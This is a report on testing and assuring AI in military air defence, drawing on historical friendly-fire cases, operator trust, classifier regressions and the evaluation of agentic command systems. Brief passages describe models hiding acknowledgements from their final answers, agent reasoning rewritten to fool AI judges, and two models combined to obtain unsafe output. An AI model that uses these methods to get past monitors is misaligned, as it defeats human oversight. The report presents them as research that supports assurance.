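In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an investigator with the full log would learn more than an operator who read only the answer. The exact rates depend on how researchers score the text. Three scoring methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

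Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affected its answer. They stopped the model before and after each step, let it finish 50 times from each point, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model checked its work twice in almost the same words. One check changed nothing, while the other uncovered an error and raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

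Other language models, given only the text, picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score the measurements allowed. A model trained for the task did fairly well when the final answer was wrong and poorly when the answer was right. In 61% of one reasoning model's responses, the correct answer was already more likely than not at the first step and stayed that way, which means much of the reasoning added little. These were small models solving mathematics problems, and larger ones reading intelligence reports may behave differently.

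Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that people can use a model's written reasoning to detect unsafe behaviour even if it doesn't fully match the model's computation. A wrong coordinate in the text, for example, gives an investigator something to check, though the absence of errors is only weak evidence that the answer is sound.

### What happens when people use explanations

DARPA began a programme on explainable AI in 2016, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *Managing Expectations*. The programme aimed to replace "black box" models with ones that people could understand and work with. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting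 them could make performance worse.

Some of the strongest evidence for explanations comes from visual inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers made 9,600 judgements about whether electronic products had defects, and radiologists made 5,650 about chest X-rays. All of them had advice from an AI, but only some also saw a heat map. Factory workers and radiologists both did better with the map, and in the factory it cut the median error rate to about a fifth. The map showed workers where to look, so they could check for a scratch themselves. A radar operator can't check an echo by eye in the same way, so the benefit may be smaller.

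Explanations also helped in a task closer to weapons assignment. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* reports that people allocated resources better with a planning agent, and trusted it more, when it explained its decisions. The work led to a three-year project on maritime intelligence with Australia's defence science agency.

Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2003 that explaining a decision aid's errors increased people's trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve them. Their experiments, described in the research review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), used a simulated aid that made either half or twice as many errors as people working alone. Students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs, and some of them read an explanation of the aid's errors, for example that shade from a tree can look like a person.

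Automation bias is undue reliance on a machine's advice. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to flag and followed its wrong advice when it contradicted instruments they knew were fully reliable. Students without the aid did better on this monitoring task. Patriot missile crews faced the same danger in Iraq in 2003.

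Researchers therefore need to measure trust and decisions separately. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) distinguishes trust, an attitude that people report in a questionnaire, from reliance, which researchers observe in behaviour. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people watching for cyberattacks on drones, records each person's decision before and after they see the AI's advice. It distinguishes switching to the AI's answer when the AI is right from keeping one's own answer when the AI is wrong.

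A hypothetical example shows why both are needed. Suppose a crew and a classifier disagree about 30 tracks, and the crew's first answer is wrong on 20 and right on 10.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Crew was wrong and switches to the AI (20 tracks) | 10 | 16 |
| Crew was right and keeps its answer (10 tracks) | 8 | 2 |
| Times the crew follows the AI (30 tracks) | 12 | 24 |
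| Correct final decisions (30 tracks) | 18 | 18 |

With explanations, the crew follows the AI classifier twice as often but makes no more correct decisions. The explanations would probably look successful on a trust questionnaire. But the crew also becomes much worse at catching the classifier's mistakes, and catching them is the usual reason for keeping a human in the loop.

Some measures in current studies can't show whether explanations help operators. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) had people sort real security alerts from false ones. It measured "trust calibration" with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, but a high score shows well-calibrated trust only if the system deserves it. It also counted how often people changed their minds after reading an explanation. That count is useful only alongside the study's separate measure of accuracy,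 because people can change a right answer to a wrong one.

None of these experiments tested air defence crews under attack, who would have much less time. If 20 sea-skimming missiles flying at 250 metres per second appear 30 kilometres away, they arrive in 120 seconds. A crew that spent eight seconds on an explanation for each missile would need 160 seconds.

### Should an opaque system be allowed to fire?

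The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The best argument for such a ban is that a network can pass its tests for the wrong reason, for example by recognising the background noise of a test range. Engineers who could see what it relied on would reject it before it failed in combat. And if an opaque weapon kills civilians, investigators may not be able to find out what went wrong, who was responsible or whether it will happen again.

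Supporters of opaque systems can reply that a ban would also lead to deaths. Suppose a readable classifier detects 80% of missiles and an opaque one detects 90%. In an attack by 20 missiles, the readable one would miss four on average and the opaque one two. People can learn to predict a weapon's effects from extensive testing without understanding its model's weights. Requiring an explanation for every decision might simply encourage developers to supply plausible explanations that nobody has checked.

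Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, gives priority to performance. He argued in July 2026 that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the military should "let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). He also thinks simulations and exercises will be the key to pilots' trust in uncrewed combat aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). The UK directive takes a similar position on testing but insists on meaningful human control. Testers can measure reliability, and the case for relying on it is strongest when time is short, because an explanation that arrives too late is worthless. Human decisions are also partly opaque, since an officer who fires within two seconds may give an honest but incomplete account of why.

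It is hard to show that the AI is better in the conditions where it will fight, because a good test score may not carry over to them, as with the classifier at the coastal base. Vendors' assurances don't show this either. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, the technology chief of the counter-drone company Epirus, told a conference that trust is crucial when a crew has only seconds and that the case for the company's directed-energy weapons is "physics fact". Physics can show that a beam will disable a drone, but not that the software has correctly identified the drone as hostile.

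Considering testers and operators separately narrows the dispute over explanations. Testers have weeks to find out what a model relies on, and a military has little excuse for fielding a gun turret before they have tried, even if the gunner never sees a heat map. During an attack, the gunner has more use for a calibrated confidence score and a clear warning that the system is outside the conditions it was designed for.

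Early-warning crews may have several minutes, and a mistake could start a nuclear war, so the case for giving them more information is much stronger. Independent evidence may help them more than an explanation of the AI's output. Such evidence helped officers recognise the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, and the UK directive recommends identifying alternative sources of information whenever an AI advises an operator. A separate radar can show that the satellite data are wrong, which even an accurate explanation of how the model read those data may not do.

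## What has combat shown that testing missed?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The inquiries into those two losses give an unusually detailed public account of how an automated air defence system can fail in war.

Patriot classified objects using rules written by engineers, so the case concerns conventional automation and its crews. So do the cases of the warships USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024. A learned classifier would work with similar crews, radios and transponders, but there is much less public evidence of how learned components have performed in combat.

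### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into how a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, coming straight at them. The system queried the aircraft by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard.

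Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

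The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but it had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. If the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, those codes wouldn't have helped. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture.

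The board found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, by the Army Research Laboratory psychologist Hawley (2007), puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, though this may refer to a different part of the engagement. The crew might have had time to radio the neighbouring battery in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

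The American and British summaries emphasize different causes. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how the Army used it.

### An order that launched a missile

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. Because the computers were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired immediately. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18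 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the official summary found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but did not explain the misidentification. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings because its commander had asked for a review of them. The fuller explanation therefore depends on Hawley, who led the Army's later study of the crews and whose team had read documents from the inquiries.

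Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, recalls other false tracks in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004). He writes that the screens sometimes showed friendly aircraft as incoming ballistic missiles and sometimes showed missiles where there was nothing.

### What the tests had already found

Hawley found that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem and crews had not learned about it in training. The programme assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, and no test checked whether they could. When crews did badly in tests, officials usually called it a training problem to solve later, but most of those problems were never addressed.

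The weakness of IFF was also known. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the encrypted mode had performed poorly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Testing had therefore revealed two of the main technical weaknesses, but not what a crew would do when a wrong classification coincided with a silent transponder.

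Friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, which made such errors more likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If IFF had failed on 1% of those sorties, about 410 friendly flights would have given no reply, or about 45 for every missile. A missing reply alone would therefore have been poor evidence that an object was hostile.

The two friendly aircraft Patriot shot down amount to an error rate of 18% across its 11 engagements, but only one aircraft per 20,500 sorties overall. Under the rule for failure-free trials, testers would need about 61,500 friendly flights without a shootdown to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below one in 20,500, and no exercise is that large. Testers had a better chance of preventing the losses by investigating the misclassifications they had already seen.

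The Defense Science Board recommended repairing IFF, giving air defence units a better shared picture, and giving operators more control over Patriot's actions. The Army wrote new software and tried a larger command team at battalion level. In the operational test of these changes, Hawley's team still saw friendly-fire errors far too often, along with dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. The crews had not met their training goals before the test, which made it hard to judge the new software. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use it than the standard provided. According to Hawley, these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software. This evidence is nearly 20 years old and doesn't describe the current Patriot.

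*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents are more likely when developers first hear from operators during final testing, because by then it is too late to change the basic design. One of its examples is Patriot's failure to stop a Scud missile in 1991. GAO traced the failure to a small timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. After about 100 hours, the radar was looking in the wrong place for the Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. A test that left the system running for several days could have revealed the fault.

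### Two warships

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, discusses the Patriot losses alongside the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down the airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. The radar would have passed an accuracy test, because the error lay in how the crew interpreted its data. Hawley notes that researchers discussed the case widely, yet the Patriot programme's assessments of human performance never mentioned it.

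On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. The ship had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the carrier's strike group. Both crew members ejected. Gettysburg fired a second missile that passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

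Navy investigators found that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed intermittently during the deployment and that the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also dropped out repeatedly. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong given the information available, and found that action at several levels could have prevented the loss.

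The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions poor integrated training, weak backup among the crew and a lack of cohesion, but not the faulty equipment. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which drew on the 152-page investigation, describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. TWZ reports that a senior officer said the IFF problem existed across the fleet, so the fault was on many ships before combat drew attention to it. Another officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

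### What carries over to learned systems

Patriot's error rate of two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements can't be used to estimate how often a neural network would make the same mistake. A network trained on many recordings of landing aircraft might do better than Patriot's broad criteria.

The British board could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend tighter ones, but investigators of a neural network would have to run it on data from many descending aircraft to see which ones it classified as missiles.

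The problem of a silent transponder carries over to learned systems almost unchanged. If nearly every friendly aircraft in the training data answers IFF, a network can learn to treat silence as a sign of an enemy. Testing would miss this shortcut if the friendly aircraft in the test data also answered. The risk that crews will trust a wrong classification also remains, and it may grow if a learned system is right more often, because crews then get less practice at catching its errors.

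### Tests that could have caught the failures

Most of the failures could have appeared in a test designed to look for them.

| Failure in combat | A test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Patriot classified a descending aircraft as a missile | Run recorded friendly flights, including landings, through the classifier |
| The crew fired on a wrong classification | Insert false tracks into crew trials and count the launches |
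| The Tornado's transponder failed without warning | Cut its power in different ways and check the cockpit display |
| The battery lacked its own link to headquarters | Run a trial with the communications equipment missing |
| An order to get ready caused a launch | Rehearse the new procedure on a simulator before using it |
| Vincennes' crew reported a climbing aircraft as descending | Give crews several tasks at once and compare their reports with the recorded data |
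| Gettysburg's crew didn't know IFF had failed | Switch IFF off during an exercise and time how long the crew takes to notice |

These trials need a realistic mix of tracks. If a test day has 20 missiles and five friendly aircraft, crews learn that most tracks are hostile, and a crew that fires at everything is right 80% of the time. Testers can't reproduce thousands of friendly flights for each missile, but they can run long sessions in which nothing hostile appears.

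The loss of the F/A-18 on 2 April would have been the hardest to foresee. Commanders introduced the standby procedure after 22 March, so no pre-war test could have covered it. A short rehearsal would have shown what the order did in automatic mode, but someone would have had to recognise that a change in procedure needed testing even though the software was the same.

### Claimed and verified interception rates

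An interception rate depends on what counts as a success and which missiles are included. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long dispute between the Army and two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over the Patriot's success rate in 1991. Iraqi Scuds often broke up in flight, so a Patriot could explode beside a piece of the missile while the warhead continued to the ground. The Army eventually claimed success rates of over 70% in Saudi Arabia and over 40% in Israel. The US General Accounting Office found that only about 9% of engagements had the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead.

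The 2003 result is better supported. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements. Other sensors confirmed eight as successes, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. Even if all nine succeeded, they would show only that the success rate was at least 72%, with 95% confidence.

The count of nine out of nine also leaves out six Iraqi missiles that Patriot didn't engage because of where they were predicted to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Ignoring a missile that will land in empty desert is sensible, but the rate is for engagements, not for all missiles launched. In *Patriots hold your applause* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information adds that Patriot faced no Scuds, only slower missiles, and couldn't handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board agreed that the ballistic missiles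 were relatively slow, but thought their short range and the need to intercept them high up made them somewhat demanding targets.

Israel's best-known interception rate is from April 2024, when its military spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that 99% of more than 300 Iranian drones and missiles were intercepted. That figure combines slow drones with ballistic missiles and includes those that American and other allied forces shot down, so it doesn't measure how well any one weapon performed, let alone a learned component inside it. Manson reports that Maven has detected Iranian missiles headed for Israel but gives no detection rate.

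The 95% figure that Ukraine's defence ministry gives for its new interceptor measures automation, not its interception rate. The ministry doesn't report how many launches failed.

| Case | Figure | What it counts | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 1991 | Over 70% in Saudi Arabia, over 40% in Israel | Successful engagements, by the Army's assessment | Strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% |
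| Patriot, 2003 | 9 of 9 | Ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas | Other sensors confirmed 8 |
| Israel and its partners, April 2024 | 99% | Drones and missiles stopped by any means | A military spokesman's statement |
| Ukrainian interceptor | 95% | Share of the interception cycle that is automated | Reported combat successes, with no total |

### The 2026 war with Iran

The most direct claim that AI protected forces in the war with Iran came from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command. He told a Senate committee in May 2026 that a small team had used AI tools since the first day of the war to warn aircraft of Iranian threats. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that the tool takes top-secret intelligence, converts the relevant data to a lower classification and sends it to cockpits and drone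 control stations in two to three seconds, a process that had taken people 20 to 30 minutes.

That speed would be valuable to a pilot approaching a missile battery. Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" in 60 days. The claim is plausible, and a commander made it to Congress, but the only performance figure in the testimony Seck quotes is for speed. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know how many warnings were correct, how many threats the tool missed, and how often crews changed course because of a warning, and would need an estimate of the losses without the tool.

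Most public information about AI in this war concerns its use in attacks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US forces used AI to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That number is not evidence of how accurately a defensive system would identify an incoming drone.

Friendly fire has also destroyed aircraft in this war. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack on 2 March, and that all six crew members survived. The announcement did not specify what kind of weapon was responsible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that unnamed sources suspect at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. TWZ's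 *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays an account, which TWZ could not confirm, that a single jet fired three missiles.

On 4 December, a US F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and the pilot survived. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", and a full investigation is under way (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

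Neither investigation appears to have published its findings, and no official statement attributes either incident to AI. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait* discusses the March losses as a warning about AI weapons. The warning may be reasonable, but the losses don't support it unless an inquiry finds that AI played a part. If a pilot in a Kuwaiti fighter made the mistake, the case may have little to do with automated air defence.

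### Why combat evidence is hard to use

Combat exposes systems to real enemies, tired crews and broken equipment, which no test range fully reproduces, but it rarely leaves a complete record. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the Pentagon's operational testers can't see the Army's data on Patriot in Ukraine. Armed forces and manufacturers also have reasons to publicise successes and say little about misses.

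Errors that cause no damage are especially easy to overlook. Hawley recalls several anecdotal reports that Patriot nearly engaged friendly aircraft in 1991. None of those aircraft was lost, and the Army ended the war with more confidence in the automatic mode. Counting those near misses and the friendly tracks the batteries had followed might have revealed the danger 12 years before the Tornado was lost.

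Changes in terminology can also make incidents harder to count. According to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), the Pentagon announced on 6 December 2026 that it would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Researchers comparing losses over time will have to search for both terms.

Even a complete record would go out of date, because an enemy whose drones keep getting shot down has a reason to change their shape, route or speed. Testers need separate trials with altered targets to measure how quickly performance falls when the enemy adapts.

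## How can a system be assured when it keeps changing or acts as an agent?

When an enemy changes the shape or route of its drones, the defenders can retrain their classifier on recordings of the changed drones, but the old test results may no longer apply. An AI agent, which uses tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps, can change its behaviour after testing even if nobody retrains it.

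### How retraining can erase an ability

A neural network can abruptly lose an old ability when it trains on new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) measured this in a network that finds drones in infrared video. The network was trained on three public datasets in turn. Most drones in the first dataset were medium-sized in the image, while 88% of those in the last were tiny (smaller than about 16 by 16 pixels) and none were large (about 64 by 64 pixels or more). A unit might make a similar change if it retrained a detector to spot drones further away.

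The table shows how well the network found drones in the first dataset, before and after it trained on the last one. The score combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

| Size of drone in the image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Small | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Medium | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Large | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| All | 0.64 | 0.07 |

The network gained little in return, since its best score on the last dataset was only 0.08.

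Training corrects the errors a network makes on the examples it is given. The examples in this stage included no large drones, so training did nothing to preserve the network's ability to find them. Nguyen and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively. They also found that the trained weights changed less in this stage than in the previous one, even though the previous stage had done little harm. Testers therefore can't assume that a small change in the weights means a small change in behaviour.

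Mixing old examples into the new training data helped. With 300 images from the first dataset, divided equally among the four sizes, the network kept an overall score of 0.36. When the team picked the images at random within each size, the network kept 0.45. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference may be due to chance. Both are well below 0.64.

Radar classifiers have the same problem when developers add new target types, according to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025). *P-SER* (2026) presents a radar method that adds new types more reliably without keeping examples of the old ones. This could help a programme that has to return an ally's recordings, but testers would still need recordings of the old targets to check that the new version recognises them.

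### When overall recall hides a loss

The classifier at the coastal base missed most sea-skimmers, the enemy's usual weapon there. Suppose the developer retrains it on many more examples of them. Testers then run the old and new versions on the same 200 missile recordings, with missile types mixed in the proportions the enemy uses.

| | Old version detects | New version detects | Newly detected | Newly missed |
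|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimmers (180) | 72 | 144 | 76 | 4 |
| High flyers (20) | 20 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| All missiles (200) | 92 | 156 | 76 | 12 |

Overall recall rises from 46% to 78%, but recall on high flyers falls from 100% to 60%. If the enemy then switched to using high flyers for nine in ten of its missiles, the new version would detect 62% of all missiles, while the old one would detect 94%.

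The last column counts cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Machine learning researchers call these negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as their share of all test cases, which here is 12 in 200, or 6%. The rate is useful because improvements elsewhere can't cancel it out.

Some negative flips are not caused by new data. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) cites experiments in which two models that differed only in their random starting weights still produced many negative flips.

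Updated language models also fail some problems that their earlier versions solved. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive releases of small open models. On one programming test, the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more such failures in updates that brought smaller gains. If that holds for military classifiers, frequent small updates could keep introducing new errors for little overall improvement.

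### Regression tests, staged release and monitoring

A regression test, which reruns the cases the old version got right, would need a separate pass mark for each kind of missile at the coastal base. Twenty high-flying missiles are enough to expose the loss in the example. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of all eight disagreements favouring the old version would be 1 in 256. But if recall had fallen by only five percentage points, testers would expect just one new miss among the twenty, which could easily be luck.

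Testers should also repeat the attack tests after a model update. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an updated model can misclassify an altered input that the old model classified correctly.

If the new version passes, the programme can release it in stages. The new version can first run in the background at a working base, where it processes live radar data but raises no alarms. Analysts examine the tracks on which the old and new versions disagree. One battery then uses the new version for real, and the others follow if it does well. Since almost all live tracks are harmless, the background stage mostly measures false alarms. It also can't reveal a missile that both versions miss.

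Drift monitoring means checking for changes in the data after release. Suppose a radar records 1,000 tracks a week, and 150 normally fly below 100 metres. If the tracks are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 11, so a monitor could raise an alert at 184 low tracks in a week, three standard deviations above normal. The alert would show that the traffic had changed, but not whether recall had fallen, because nobody would yet have checked what the tracks were.

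The choice of baseline also affects whether a monitor detects gradual change. If the number of low tracks rises by two a week, a monitor that compares each week with the one before will not raise an alert, even after two years. A monitor with a fixed baseline of 150 would raise one after about 17 weeks.

When an update fails, the unit can return to the earlier version if someone has kept it and it still works with the current radar software. In the example, this would restore recall on high flyers but reduce overall recall to 46% again. Running both versions and accepting an alarm from either would detect 168 of the 200 missiles, or 84%, but would also produce more false alarms. Sheng and Lu tried using software to send only the riskiest cases back to the old model. Those cases are hard to predict, and no single warning sign worked best for every task and update.

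### Fast updates and the cost of retesting

Testers can estimate how many more missiles would get through if they delayed a new version to retest it. Suppose the enemy fires ten missiles a week at the coastal base, still mostly sea-skimmers. The old version misses 5.4 a week on average and the new one 2.2, so a four-week retest would let through about 13 more missiles than immediate release. But if the enemy switched to high flyers after the release, the new version would miss 3.2 more missiles a week than the old one until somebody noticed and restored the old version.

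The balance depends on how soon the enemy finds the weakness, how fast the defenders can respond, and how long the test takes. Running two models on stored recordings may take only hours, so there is little reason to skip it. A trial with crews and target drones may take weeks to arrange.

Pentagon officials have disagreed about how much testing is practical. The US Department of Defense manual requires operational testing to keep pace with the model's development and continue while the system is in use. USD(R&E), the Pentagon's research and engineering office, calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past". But Beyrodt (2023), a test design director, wrote in *Test Design Policies and Practices* that continuous operational testing of systems with AI "is not executable". Beyrodt instead proposed testing the delivered system first and including regression tests in follow-on operational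 testing.

These positions are easier to reconcile if "continuous" testing means automated tests on recordings, and crew trials are reserved for larger changes. Someone still has to decide which changes are large, and the size of the change in the weights is a poor way to judge.

### Agent Network

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents for command and control (directing and coordinating forces). According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The project builds on the command software behind Maven and involves the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America.

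Agent Network covers battle management as well as targeting, so evidence about such agents also matters for defence. The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but the announcement sets no pass marks. The manual on operational testing excludes generative AI, so it offers little help if the agents run on language models.

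Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in May that the question about military AI in general was now "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users (Stanley, 2026). He cited the war with Iran, but success in that war would be weak evidence about a network of agents launched a month later. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

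### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues examined whether existing tests could support promises like these. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices, in four clusters, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

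| Cluster | What ordinary tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent works out new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems stay the same | The set of tools and agents can grow after approval |
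| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Early differences carry over into later steps |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without a new software version |
| Stability | The objective is fixed | The agent can reorder its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents exchange free text that no specification covers |
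| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | The agent adapts, delegates and works quickly |

One of their scenarios is an agent that maintains a shared picture of the sea and air around a group of warships. It decides which radars, aircraft and submarines to query, and it keeps its memory from one watch to the next. Suppose it receives a faint echo at night and infers a fishing boat. The officer who takes over in the morning sees "fishing boat" on the screen and can't tell that the label is a guess. The agent may also rely on that guess when it interprets the next echo. It now behaves differently from the agent that passed testing, but nothing triggers a retest because its software hasn't changed.

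Experiments are also harder to interpret when an agent can choose which sensors to consult. If testers add jamming and the agent responds by consulting different sensors, either the jamming or the change of sensors could make its picture of the situation worse.

Composability fails when agents that work well separately produce a bad result together. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, each of two language models complied with less than 3% of harmful requests, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe output 43% of the time. The experiment didn't involve a military system, but it shows why testers need to attack the whole system.

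These problems affect the argument that connects the evidence to the claim in an assurance case. The agent may have passed every test, but the results no longer justify a conclusion about how it will behave in service. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without running tests of their own. They note that classified programmes may have solved problems that remain open in the public record.

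### Narrow claims that testers can support

They conclude that testers can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control", but could support narrower ones as the methods mature. They see promise in four approaches.

One approach is to limit the agent's mission. A programme might approve a naval agent only to track surface ships for one task group, with named sensors and no authority to assign weapons. Testers can then sample conditions within those limits. Developers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Wartime conditions are harder to specify because an enemy can deliberately create conditions outside the limits.

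Checking every step an agent takes catches failures that a correct final answer would hide. For example, an agent might correctly report four missiles after ignoring one radar and counting another's track twice. A tester could require the agent to consult two independent sensors before it changes a track from unknown to hostile, and check the log of every run for that order. Such rules cover only the errors testers have thought of.

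Language models can review the logs for other errors, but they make mistakes too. In one study cited in the review, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions. This raised the rate at which AI judges wrongly passed failed runs by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend AI judges for exploration and sorting, but not for certification.

Separate software can enforce limits at runtime without relying on the agent's judgement. It checks each proposed action against written rules and blocks forbidden ones before they take effect. For example, it could stop the naval agent from sending any command to a missile launcher. A Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on autonomous systems recommends runtime assurance, along with certification for particular tasks. However, a permitted action can still be unwise. The agent might point all its sensors in the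 wrong direction without breaking any rule.

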